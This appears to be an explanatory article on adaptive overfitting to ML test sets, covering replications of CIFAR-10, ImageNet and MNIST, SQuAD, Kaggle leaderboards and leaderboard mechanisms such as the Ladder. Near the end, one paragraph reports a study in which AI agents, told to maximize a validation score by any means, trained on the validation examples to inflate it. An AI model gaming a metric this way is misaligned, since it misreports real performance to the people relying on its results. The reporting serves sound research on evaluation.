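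The remaining 3.6 points could be adaptive overfitting, but they could also have other causes. Some workers select images more readily than others, whatever the images show, and the correction ignores the noise this adds. The old images also passed two rounds of human judgement, once when ImageNet's makers collected them and again in the replication. The new images passed only the replication's round, so they may be less typical by ImageNet's original standards.

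The correction also lowered the slope for the models in this reanalysis from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09 either way. Later ImageNet models therefore no longer appear to gain more on the new images than on the old ones. But a slope of 1 still means that each point gained on the old test set came with a point gained on the new one. At the lower end of the margin, 0.92, about 8% of the measured progress would not carry over to new images.

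### Why the scores fall on a line

Changing the images could easily have changed the ranking, so the straight line needs an explanation. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model as an illustration rather than as the true cause. In it, a classifier with skill $s$ has probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$ of correctly classifying an image with difficulty $\tau$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and rises towards 100% as skill exceeds difficulty.

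Let the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A classifier's accuracy $A$ is the average of $\Phi(s-\tau)$ over all the images. To find it, note that $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ is at most $s-\tau$, or in other words that $Z+\tau$ is at most $s$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. Therefore

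$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides puts accuracy on what statisticians call the probit scale, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale accuracy is a linear function of skill. Write the formula once for the old test set and once for the new, and eliminate $s$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) + v, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}.$$

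$u$ and $v$ are the same for every classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line, and their ranking can change only by chance. Harder new images make $v$ negative. If the new images vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, $u$ is 1.

This explanation assumes that an image's difficulty is a single number, the same for all classifiers. If one network did worse on dark photographs and another on cluttered ones, a new test set with more dark photographs would change their ranking. The data suggest that such differences mattered little for these models. On ImageNet, the probit line fits the whole range from 21% to 83% accuracy, including Fisher vectors, and fits better than a straight line in percentage points.

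### How much the slope proves

The model also shows that a slope above 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it seems. With $u=1$ and $v=-0.47$, which roughly fit the CIFAR-10 results, classifiers that score 90% and 95% on the old images score about 79% and 88% on the new ones, almost the same as on the fitted line. This calculation assumes the same increase in difficulty for every classifier and no extra robustness for the better ones. The better classifiers drop less only because the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points when accuracy is closer to 100%.

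Error rates, however, grew by a larger factor for the better models. The weakest CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose by a factor of 1.9, from 16.7% to 32.1%, while the best model's rose by a factor of 2.8, from 1.6% to 4.5%. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* had already reported this pattern. Whether progress was faster or slower on the new images than on the old therefore depends on whether it is measured by accuracy or by relative change in error rate.

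The effect reverses near the bottom of the range. As the Fisher vector models on ImageNet improved from 21.2% to 35.1% on the original test set, their accuracy on the new images rose only from 15.0% to 24.1%, a slope of about 0.65. A constant shift on the probit scale produces much the same pattern, because very low scores have little room to fall. Overfitting would also produce diminishing returns like these in percentage points, but the three models differ mainly in size.

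The probit scale removes most of this distortion. On that scale, a line from the weakest to the strongest CIFAR-10 model has a slope of about 1.04, and a line from AlexNet to PNASNet on ImageNet has a slope of about 0.94. With a slope of exactly 1, PNASNet would have scored about 73.7% on the new ImageNet images instead of 72.2%. That 1.5-point shortfall might reflect some adaptive overfitting, or new images that vary more in difficulty, but it is small compared with PNASNet's 28-point lead over AlexNet on the new images. The replication therefore rules out the possibility that most of the later progress was false, though it doesn't show that better models are more robust.

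An equal loss for every model, which neither the slope nor the ranking would reveal, is harder to exclude. On ImageNet, the 3.6 points that remain after the correction put a rough ceiling on such a loss. CIFAR-10 has no similar correction, and some of the checks there sit awkwardly with the idea that the new images are different at all:

- The replicators trained a network to tell old images from new ones. Its best accuracy was 53.1%, hardly better than guessing.
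- They added half of the new images to the training data and tested on the other half, which raised one network's accuracy from 84.9% to at most 85.4%.
- They asked nine graduate students to label the images that models found hardest. On average the students did 0.8 points better on the new ones.

Even if people and networks can't tell the two test sets apart, another of the replicators' experiments provides the best evidence that the old scores weren't inflated. They moved the old CIFAR-10 test images into the training set, held out 10,000 of the original training images in their place, and retrained three networks. They did this five times with different held-out images. Researchers had developed these network designs while watching scores on the old test images, so if the designs suited those images in particular, accuracy should have been lower on the newly held-out ones. It was slightly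 higher in 14 of the 15 runs. A similar experiment with one ImageNet network also found no drop.

This makes a large equal loss unlikely, though the evidence covers only four networks. The training images aren't entirely fresh either, because researchers also adjust their designs to fit the training data well. Recht and colleagues recommend that future benchmark makers hide a second test set for several years, as Kaggle does with its private leaderboard during a competition.

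### Whether to call the drop overfitting

Many readers will think that a model which falls from 93% to 85% on nearly identical pictures has overfitted to something, and *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* partly supports that view. It does not attribute the drop to reuse of the test set, but it describes the accuracy numbers as brittle, because a tiny, natural change in the data erased the equivalent of several years of progress for common networks. On ImageNet, with five guesses allowed per image, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, which is between the scores of the 2013 and 2014 winners on the original data (89% and 93%).

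Benjamin Recht later distinguished adaptive overfitting from two other things that people call overfitting. Statistical overfitting is ordinary sampling error. Contextual overfitting occurs when new data differ from the data used to build the model. In these terms, the replications found little adaptive overfitting and a good deal of contextual overfitting.

The reanalysis makes the models' brittleness on ImageNet look less alarming. People were also less likely to say that the new images matched their labels, so some of the apparent brittleness was a response to images that were less clear to everyone. The concern remains for CIFAR-10, because students in the small labelling experiment had no more trouble with the new images than with the old.

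Model rankings held up well on the new test sets, and the ranking is mainly what someone needs when choosing between two classifiers. But the old scores were too high for every model tested, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether a classifier is accurate enough to use. *ImageNot* (2024), which compares model rankings on ImageNet and a very different dataset, also distinguishes relative performance, which can survive a change of data, from absolute accuracy, which typically drops sharply even when the change is small.

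## Does the finding hold when the new test data come from the same source?

The finding mostly holds. On 50,000 handwritten digits that MNIST's creators prepared but never released, ten models had error rates 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points higher than on the public test set, and only models with nearly equal scores changed rank. In Kaggle competitions, the best entries typically scored less than one point lower on the hidden data than on the public data. When researchers deliberately tuned models on the test set, they inflated accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, but by up to 2.8 points on a task with only about 500 test examples.

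These results are easier to interpret than the replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where a drop could mean either overfitting or harder images. If the old and new test sets are random samples from the same distribution, the distribution gap is zero, so any drop too large to be sampling error must come from the adaptivity gap. This comparison would also reveal overfitting that lowered every model's score equally, which the replications could have missed.

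### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST's images come from a larger collection of handwriting held by NIST, the US standards institute. The creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow then. The other 50,000 disappeared. In *Cold Case* (2019), Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the missing digits from the NIST originals.

The only recipe for MNIST was two paragraphs from 1994, which described fairly precisely which digits to select but not how to crop, shrink and centre them. When Yadav and Bottou followed it, their training set had one zero too many and one eight too few. They also used an unusual image-shrinking routine they knew from some old software, and their first version looked right but didn't match MNIST pixel for pixel.

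To improve their reconstruction, Yadav and Bottou looked for digits they could recognize in both versions. For example, the lightest zero in their training set corresponded to the lightest zero in MNIST's, so they adjusted their program until it reproduced the grey pixels along that digit's edges. Eventually a matching algorithm could pair up most of the 60,000 training images, and they used the worst pairs to find the remaining mistakes. The extra zero was a duplicate that MNIST's creators had removed. Yadav and Bottou used only training images for this tuning, so the public test digits had no influence on the reconstruction.

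LeNet-5, a small neural network from the 1990s, had an error rate of 0.82% on the 10,000 public test digits and 0.81% on the rebuilt versions of the same digits, so the reconstruction made practically no difference. On the 50,000 lost digits, its error rate was 1.08%. The table gives this comparison for ten models. The four TF-KR models come from an online MNIST challenge.

| Model | Error on 10,000 public digits | Error on 50,000 lost digits | Increase (points) |
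|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 |
| TF-KR b | 0.86% | 0.97% | 0.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 |
| TF-KR d | 0.58% | 0.69% | 0.11 |
| TF-KR c | 0.46% | 0.56% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 |
| TF-KR a | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 |

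Two pairs of models swapped ranks, LeNet-5 with TF-KR b and VGG-11 with ResNet-18. On the public test set, the models in each pair had differed by only four misclassified digits. From the worst model to the best, the error rate fell by 2.71 points on the public digits and by 2.87 points on the lost ones, so all of the improvement carried over to the lost digits.

All ten models did worse on the lost digits, though. Chance is a partial explanation. The models share a single public test set, so if its digits happened to be slightly easy, all ten would score better on it. The increase in error is about 2.3 times the standard deviation expected from sampling alone for LeNet-5, and about 2.7 times for the simple neural network. Differences that large can arise by chance, but they are unusual.

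The nearest-neighbour method labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits, and the main thing to tune is how many to use. That leaves little opportunity to overfit the test set, yet the method's error rate rose about as much as LeNet-5's, which suggests that the public digits were slightly easy. They were also not a perfectly random sample, since nearly half came from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau whose handwriting was very clean. But Yadav and Bottou doubt that this affects the totals much, because models make few errors on clean digits.

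Even if adaptive overfitting caused the whole increase, about twenty-five years of reuse would have made the measured error less than half a percentage point too low. That is small compared with the differences between the methods, but not compared with the best error rates. VGG-11's error rate was 43% higher on the lost set than on the original test set.

Picking settings on the public digits also worked well. The best number of neighbours and the best settings for the support vector machine were the same on both sets. The simple neural network did best with 700 hidden units on the public digits and 1,100 on the lost ones, but networks in that range performed almost equally well on both. Yadav and Bottou attribute this stability to all the models being tested on the same digits.

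### New questions for SQuAD

The tests so far all involve images. SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark from 2016, consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "Isaac Newton" and a model answers "Newton", it gets an F1 of 67 out of 100, because its one word is right but it is missing half of the correct answer. By 2020 the best models scored more than 40 points above the original baseline.

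In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) collected new SQuAD questions from the same source as the originals. They drew 48 articles at random from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had used, excluding those already in its training or development data, and took the text as it stood around June 2016. Online workers then wrote 7,938 questions using the original instructions and interface, for the original pay adjusted for inflation. The procedure differed slightly in that each worker handled at most five paragraphs rather than a whole article. The distribution gap should therefore be small, but it need not be zero.

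SQuAD requires developers to upload their programs, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 of them as submitted. On average, F1 on the new questions differed from the original score by 1.5 points. A plot of the new scores against the old ones lay close to a line with a slope of 0.92, and XLNet stayed in first place. Some models in the crowded middle of the ranking moved more, such as Jenga, which fell from 62nd to 71st.

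A slope below 1 could be a mild sign of overfitting. XLNet lost 2.7 points, while a weaker model that had started 18 points behind it lost only 0.7. But Miller and colleagues also answered about 1,000 questions each from the new set and SQuAD's public development set. They averaged 95.1 on the old questions and 92.4 on the new ones, also a loss of 2.7 points. People have not overfitted to a leaderboard, so the new set probably contains a few more questions with unclear or inconsistent answers, which lower the highest scores most. Sampling alone could shift each human average by about a point, so some of XLNet's loss could still be overfitting.

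SQuAD's original data allow another check without new questions. The development set has 10,570 questions with public answers, and researchers use it heavily to choose between models. The official test set has 9,533 questions, which nobody outside the SQuAD team can see. If choosing models on the development set had led to much overfitting, scores there should be clearly higher than on the hidden test. The two sets of scores matched closely, except for three models whose developers had trained them directly on the development set. Those three stood out on the plot, so the comparison can detect severe overfitting.

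### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions provide a much broader sample than MNIST and SQuAD, which are both unusually famous benchmarks. Most of the competitions split their test data at random into public and private parts. Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 used accuracy as the score, and the other 86 used four other measures. Contestants submit answers for the whole test set without knowing which examples count towards the public score.

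Roelofs and colleagues examined the accuracy competitions at three levels of detail. The largest of these competitions, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and about 250,000 examples in each part.

They first plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the fitted line stayed close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. Widespread overfitting would have made the line flatter.

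The next analysis covered only the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In two of the four largest competitions, public and private scores were still about equal. In a speech recognition competition, private scores were slightly higher than public ones, the opposite of overfitting. In the Allstate competition, on predicting insurance purchases, accuracies were around 55% and private scores were about one point lower than public ones. Across the competitions scored by accuracy, the top submissions' public and private scores typically differed by less than one point.

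At the most detailed level, they asked whether such gaps could be due to chance. Take a submission and count its mistakes on the whole test set. Then shuffle the examples and deal them out again into two parts of the original sizes. The p-value is the probability that a random deal produces a gap between the two accuracies at least as large as the real one. If $a$ is the submission's overall accuracy, the gap has a standard deviation of about

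$$\sqrt{a(1-a)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{public}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{private}}}\right)}.$$

The Allstate competition had 59,657 public and 139,199 private examples. At 55% accuracy, the gap between public and private accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points across random splits. A one-point gap is about four standard deviations, so chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 10,000 splits.

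Without overfitting, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They were roughly even in the voting competition and in some smaller ones, but most of the large competitions had too many small p-values. Adaptive overfitting would explain why the p-values were smallest for the top 10% of submissions and closest to an even spread for each team's first submission, made before the team had seen any scores.

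The p-values somewhat exaggerate the problem. The calculation assumes that each submission has its own random split, but all the submissions in a competition share one. Many also use the same standard software, so an unlucky split affects them together. In very large test sets, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the study by Roelofs and colleagues reasonably proposed a more precise conclusion, that there is strong evidence of overfitting but that its extent is mild.

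### Outliers and small test sets

Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the difference between public and private accuracy over all the submissions in each competition. For most competitions this average was between −2 and +2 points, with about as many below zero as above. Five had larger positive differences, but for reasons other than ordinary tuning:

- In a competition on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organizers confirmed that subtleties in the split meant the two parts did not follow the same distribution.
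- A test set of about 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people.
- One competition had only 90 public test examples.
- Two others had only 209 and 100 private examples. There the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where overfitting should have made it grow.

On 100 examples, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of up to five percentage points. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove it, because they are all scored on the same 100 examples.

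Another reviewer objected to setting the brain recordings aside. The organizers had split them by person, which is sensible if the program has to work on new people. In the reviewer's experience, overfitting is worst when the two parts of a split come from similar but slightly different distributions. The Kaggle results therefore support a narrower claim, about random splits of reasonably large test sets.

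Roelofs and colleagues plot these differences against test set size and tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. But small test sets also produce large differences by chance, so the plot can't show how much of the improvement with size comes from less overfitting and how much from less noise.

The 86 competitions with other measures looked similar, with most points near the diagonal and a few outliers. This evidence is weaker because Kaggle publishes only total scores, which aren't enough to calculate margins of error for these measures. Roelofs and colleagues left changes in rank out of their main analysis. When hundreds of entries have almost the same score, a little noise can move an entry many places without any overfitting.

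### How far the Kaggle evidence reaches

Kaggle contestants have a strong reason not to overfit. According to a guide from the publisher Packt, each contestant picks a few submissions, usually two, for the final evaluation without having seen their private scores, so one who overfits to the public score is likely to lose. A researcher working on CIFAR-10 faces no such hidden test and can publish a lucky score. The analysis covered all submissions, not just the final picks, but knowing that a hidden test was coming may still have made contestants more careful throughout. Miller and colleagues also point out that Kaggle competitions don't face years of intense work by a whole research community, as SQuAD did.

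The study also left out regression, where models predict a number such as a price instead of choosing a class. A single very inaccurate prediction can dominate a regression score, so Roelofs and colleagues would have needed the individual predictions to analyze regression, and Kaggle had not released them.

A later survey, *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), covers more kinds of competition but uses a cruder measure. Bönisch and Losaria calculated how far each contestant's score moved between the public and private leaderboards, as a percentage of the range of public scores in that competition. The average was about 5–10%, which would be 2.5 to 5 points in a competition where public accuracies ran from 40% to 90%. That is much larger than the overfitting Roelofs and colleagues found, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the survey ignores the direction of each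 change. Contestants who gained on the private data raise the average as much as those who lost, so chance alone would produce a positive figure.

The largest differences in the survey had specific causes. One competition on brain tumours had only about 310 samples, and its scores were hardly distinguishable from random guessing. In a stock price competition run by the trading firm Optiver, the private scores came from later market data, so the two leaderboards did not share a source. The leaderboards also had different sources in a sales forecasting competition, where many leaders fell far down the final ranking.

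### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In all these cases, nobody knows how much the developers had tuned their models to the test data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, controlled this directly for hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Researchers should choose these on a validation set, a separate group of labelled examples, and keep the test set for the final score. For many published models, researchers broke this rule, often because the official test labels are secret, as with ImageNet.

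The experiment used five tasks, with eight models for each:

- **MNIST-1D** is a simplified version of MNIST in which each digit is a one-dimensional signal.
- **CIFAR-10** is the image benchmark from the earlier replication.
- **RTE, MRPC and CoLA** are language tasks. A model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, or whether a sentence is grammatical.

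For each model, Fregonara and colleagues repeated the following procedure 30 times.

1. Draw a training set at random from all the labelled examples, and divide the leftover examples equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Choose 30 combinations of hyperparameters at random and train a model with each.
3. Find the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy.
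4. Compare the test accuracies of these two models. The difference is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

This required training 36,000 models. The inflation can't be negative, because the second model is by definition the best of the 30 on the test set. For comparison, the fourth column of the table gives a rough estimate of the inflation if all 30 models were equally good and made unrelated mistakes.

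| Task | Test examples | Average inflation (range over eight models) | If 30 equal models made unrelated mistakes | Pairs of models that swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 points (0.7–1.6) | 3.7 points | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 points (0.1–0.2) | 0.5 points | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 points (1.3–2.8) | 4.2 points | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 points (1.0–1.6) | 2.7 points | 1 |
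| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 points (0.2–0.9) | 1.8 points | 1 |

Inflation was largest on the smallest test set and smallest on the largest, as sampling theory predicts. On every task it was between a quarter and a half of what it would be for equally good, unrelated models. One reason is that some hyperparameters are better than others, whichever examples you test them on. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the same model scored best on both the validation set and the test set, so the inflation was zero.

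When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the ranking hardly changed. One model overtook another in only two of the 40 combinations of model and task, and in both cases the two models had been almost level. The winner stayed the same on all five tasks. But when they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, that model gained at least one place in 18 of the 40 combinations. A leaderboard that mixes the two practices can therefore be quite misleading, even though tuning on the test set inflates scores only slightly.

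CIFAR-10 contributes little to the result about rankings. Its eight models differed so much in accuracy that even the unfair comparison produced only one change in order, so a stable ranking was almost guaranteed. The researchers also ran the selected CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, the 2,000 newer images from the replication. Models chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16% accuracy, and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%. The small advantage from tuning on the test set had disappeared, as expected if it was only luck, and the tuning had done no measurable harm.

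Fregonara and colleagues also find that in 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. This is only partly reassuring, because inflation always raises the score, while variation between runs goes in both directions and averages out over many runs.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment used random search. The researchers fixed all 30 combinations before seeing any scores, so only the final choice depended on the test set. This is close to choosing the models in advance, for which the bound with 30 models and 11,040 images is only about 1.8 points at 95% confidence. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps might be larger when researchers use each score to decide what to try next.

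### Agents that react to their scores

AI agents can now run that kind of search under controlled conditions. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, develop machine learning models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. In each of up to several hundred rounds, the agent wrote code, trained a model, saw its score on a validation set and decided what to change. The researchers kept a separate holdout set of the same size, which the agent never saw.

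In principle, this was enough feedback to cause substantial overfitting. The smallest validation sets had 5,000 examples, and on a two-class task of that size, the coin-toss attack could use 300 scores to inflate measured accuracy by about eight percentage points. Yet on all eight tasks, the validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout the search.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For some tasks, the researchers also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. They checked 102 models that had set a new best validation score, and 38 of them scored more than 10% better on the validation set than on the holdout set. The agents had often trained on the validation examples. Their validation scores kept improving while their holdout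 scores levelled off or got worse.

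## Do researchers learn too little from test scores to overfit?

Researchers probably overfit so little in part because they learn little from test scores. A model can overfit to a test set only if information about the test set reaches it, and little seems to. A few hundred bits are enough to describe a leading ImageNet network to an expert. AI agents could usually come close to each other's results from prompts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the formal guarantees are weaker than the experimental evidence. For a 32-token prompt, the guarantee allows an error of about 19 percentage points, while the gaps measured in the same study were below two points.

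All of these explanations count possible models. Suppose that everything a model owes to the test set would fit into a message of $b$ bits. There are $2^b$ such messages, so at most $2^b$ different models could have resulted, and the bound for models chosen in advance covers all of them:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 images and a 5% risk, the bound is 2.3 points for 10 bits, 6 points for 100 bits and 19 points for 1,000 bits. An exact score on 10,000 images can carry about 13 bits, so the worst-case bound for adaptive testing grows quickly.

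### A leaderboard that rarely gives feedback

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, limits what the scores reveal. The organizer picks a step size $\eta$, say one percentage point, and treats each submission as follows.

1. Compute its accuracy on the test set, without publishing it.
2. If the accuracy beats the best published score by more than $\eta$, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
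3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

If the best published score is 90%, submissions with 89.7%, 90.4% and 90.9% all get the answer "90%", so researchers can't tell which was best. A submission with 91.3% gets "91%".

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so there can be at most about $1/\eta$ new records. To reconstruct all the feedback, you would only need to know which submissions set a record and what score each received. For $k$ submissions, that takes roughly $(1/\eta)\log_2(k/\eta)$ bits. A smaller step reveals more, while a larger one makes the published scores cruder. The best compromise gives an error of order

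$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For a test set of 10,000 images and a 5% risk of failure, the constants in the proof give the Ladder an error bound of about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million. The bound for exact scores was 68 points after only 1,000 submissions. The Ladder's bound hardly depends on the number of submissions, but it is still loose and covers only the best score so far.

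In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added random noise to the comparisons and the published scores, which makes the error shrink as $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$. For 10,000 images, that is 2.5 points instead of 4.6, leaving out constants and logarithms. Hardt also proved that a leaderboard can't improve on the $n^{-1/3}$ rate if the scores it publishes stay very close to the actual test scores.

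The 16-point guarantee requires a step of about five points, which would be useless on CIFAR-10, where good networks often differ by less than one point. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates the step from the submissions. It publishes a new score if the gain exceeds $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the image-by-image difference between the new submission and the best earlier one. If one classifier is right and the other wrong on 2% of 10,000 images, the required gain is about 0.14 points. This version withstood the coin-toss attack in a simulation, because each new record makes the next one less likely. But the theorem doesn't cover this version.

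Blum and Hardt also applied the self-adjusting version of the Ladder to the 1,785 submissions from Kaggle's photo-quality competition. The rankings barely changed. Among the top ten, three neighbouring entries changed places on the public leaderboard, and the sixth and eighth swapped on the private one. Only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader anyway, after a correction for multiple comparisons. The Ladder would therefore have done little harm to the rankings, but this test can't show that it prevents overfitting in practice, because there was little overfitting to begin with and the contestants had been reacting to Kaggle's ordinary scores.

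### Do researchers use a Ladder without knowing it?

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder might explain why overfitting is often mild even on ordinary leaderboards. If people use the test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best, "they effectively simulate our algorithm".

Research works a bit like this, since researchers drop most ideas that don't improve the score and build on those that do. But they also see the exact scores of their failures, and they act on small gains. For example, adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.12 points, which is close to the threshold of the self-adjusting version but far below the five-point step used in the guarantee. Ignoring small fluctuations probably helps, but the theorem doesn't show that it helps enough.

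Even a strict Ladder can fail on small test sets. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues focused on medical competitions, which often have few patients. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 features, none of which had any real connection to the number contestants had to predict. About 40 of the cases determined the leaderboard score. Their attacker worked as follows.

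1. Fit a separate model to each feature and submit them all.
2. Find the last submission that set a new record, and keep its feature.
3. Combine that feature with each of the others in turn, submit all the combinations, and repeat.

After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed a mean squared error of about 0.4. On fresh data the expected error was close to 1, no better than always guessing the average. The Ladder had hidden most of the scores, but each new record still identified a feature that happened to fit the leaderboard cases.

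To prevent this, Chaibub Neto and colleagues publish the average score over a few random resamples of the test cases instead of the actual score. With ten resamples, the attacker could no longer locate the records reliably, but 1,000 resamples added too little noise to hide them. An attacker could still average out the noise by submitting the same model many times, so organizers would have to limit or check submissions. Chaibub Neto and colleagues add that most real participants would not behave this way. The Ladder also tracks a single score, and similar protection can fail when people compare models on several criteria.

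### Researchers who forget

Perhaps researchers see many scores but forget most of what they learn. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, represent a researcher's knowledge by a list of numbers $h$. In each round the researcher chooses a model based on $h$, sees its score $a$, and updates $h$ to $\psi(h,a)$. If $\psi$ can be anything, the researcher can remember every score, and the worst case applies. Zrnic and Hardt add the condition

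$$\lVert\psi(h,a)-\psi(h',a)\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert h-h'\rVert, \qquad \lambda<1.$$

In other words, if two researchers with different pasts see the same new score, the difference between them shrinks to at most $\lambda$ times its previous size. Old results therefore lose influence over time. With $\lambda=0.5$, a result keeps at most half its influence after one more round and at most a thousandth after ten.

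The proof also assumes that a researcher's knowledge has limited precision, as when people remember only the first few decimals of a score. Once an old result's influence falls below that precision, it has no effect, so the researcher behaves exactly like someone who has seen only the most recent scores.

In the simplest version of the model, with 10,000 test images, 1,000 rounds and knowledge precise to a hundredth of a percentage point, a researcher with $\lambda=0.5$ in effect remembers about 15 scores. This guarantees that overfitting stays within about 9 percentage points. With $\lambda=0.9$, the researcher remembers about 110 scores and the guarantee weakens to 23 points. More rounds would hardly change either guarantee. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the memory becomes unlimited and the worst-case bound applies again.

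Zrnic and Hardt prove something similar for the opposite habit of giving less and less weight to new results, provided that the scores contain some noise. People who cling to first impressions do this, and so do training algorithms that take smaller and smaller steps.

Machine learning research probably fits neither description. Zrnic and Hardt show that ignoring everything except the last few models and scores gives no protection, because a researcher could build the older results into each new model and so pass them on indefinitely. Similarly, Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that the ImageNet networks ResNet and DenseNet reused the data preparation and training procedures of AlexNet, which was several years older, so the influence of those choices had not faded. They also object that the hypothesis about short memories seems "ultimately untestable" and gives researchers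 no way to notice when they are overfitting.

### How many bits describe an ImageNet model?

Arora and Zhang measure how many bits it takes to describe the finished model, instead of how much the researcher remembers. Writing down a network's parameters would take many millions of bits, too many for a useful bound. But training starts from random numbers, so another team that follows the same recipe will get different parameters and about the same accuracy. If the recipe works for most random starts, the description only has to include the recipe, not the parameters.

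The length of the description depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything that anyone knew when the test set was created, and nothing discovered since. They name this referee after Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years in an American story. Because the referee knows nothing of later work, information about the test set can reach the rebuilt model only through the description.

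For example, the referee understands "Train with momentum 0.9" because researchers had studied momentum, a way of smoothing the steps of training, well before ImageNet. But the description has to explain Batch Normalization from scratch, since researchers invented it after ImageNet and may have adopted it precisely because it raised scores on test sets like ImageNet's.

Arora and Zhang count the bits as follows:

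- **English** costs 1 bit per character, roughly what good language models need to encode Wikipedia. Alternatively, it costs 10 bits per word, enough to pick one word from a list of 875. That is the size of the general vocabulary in the simplified English of aircraft maintenance manuals.
- **Equations** become diagrams of variables and operations. The diagram for batch normalization has 12 nodes and 12 arrows. The arrows take 60 bits and the labels 33, so the whole equation takes about 100.
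- **Network designs** become chains of standard parts. ResNet-152 has 152 layers, but most of them repeat, so its main chain takes only 86 bits once the description has defined the repeated block.

The table shows the results for two networks on a test set of 50,000 images. The error rates allow five guesses per image, and the bounds hold with 95% confidence. The ranges reflect the two ways of counting English.

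| Model | Can the referee know AlexNet? | Measured error | Description length | Upper bound on population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 4.49% | 426–556 bits | 7.39–7.89% |
| ResNet-152 | No | 4.49% | 729–1,032 bits | 8.49–9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | Yes | 5.29% | 362–454 bits | 8.08–8.47% |
| DenseNet-264 | No | 5.29% | 741–980 bits | 9.55–10.35% |

AlexNet is a borderline case because the 2012 ImageNet data may not have influenced its design. Its creators developed it on the 2010 version and had to submit their paper before the 2012 contest began.

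Even the loosest bound for ResNet-152 guarantees an accuracy of about 90.5%, which is higher than the 89% that the winner of the 2013 competition scored. So at least some of the later progress was almost certainly real, and we can conclude this without a new test set. But the bounds still allow for three to five points of overfitting. They are also too loose to show whether ResNet-152 is better than DenseNet-264, because their measured errors differ by only 0.8 points.

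The bit counts may also be too low. Arora and Zhang give the referee a vocabulary of 25 mathematical operations and ten types of network layer, all supposedly known by 2012. But they drew up the list in 2021, when everyone knew which parts had proved useful. An expert in 2012 would have had to choose from a longer list, and each choice would have taken more bits. Nobody could test the descriptions on a real referee either, because every living expert knows about work done since 2012.

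### Passing on a recipe in 32 tokens

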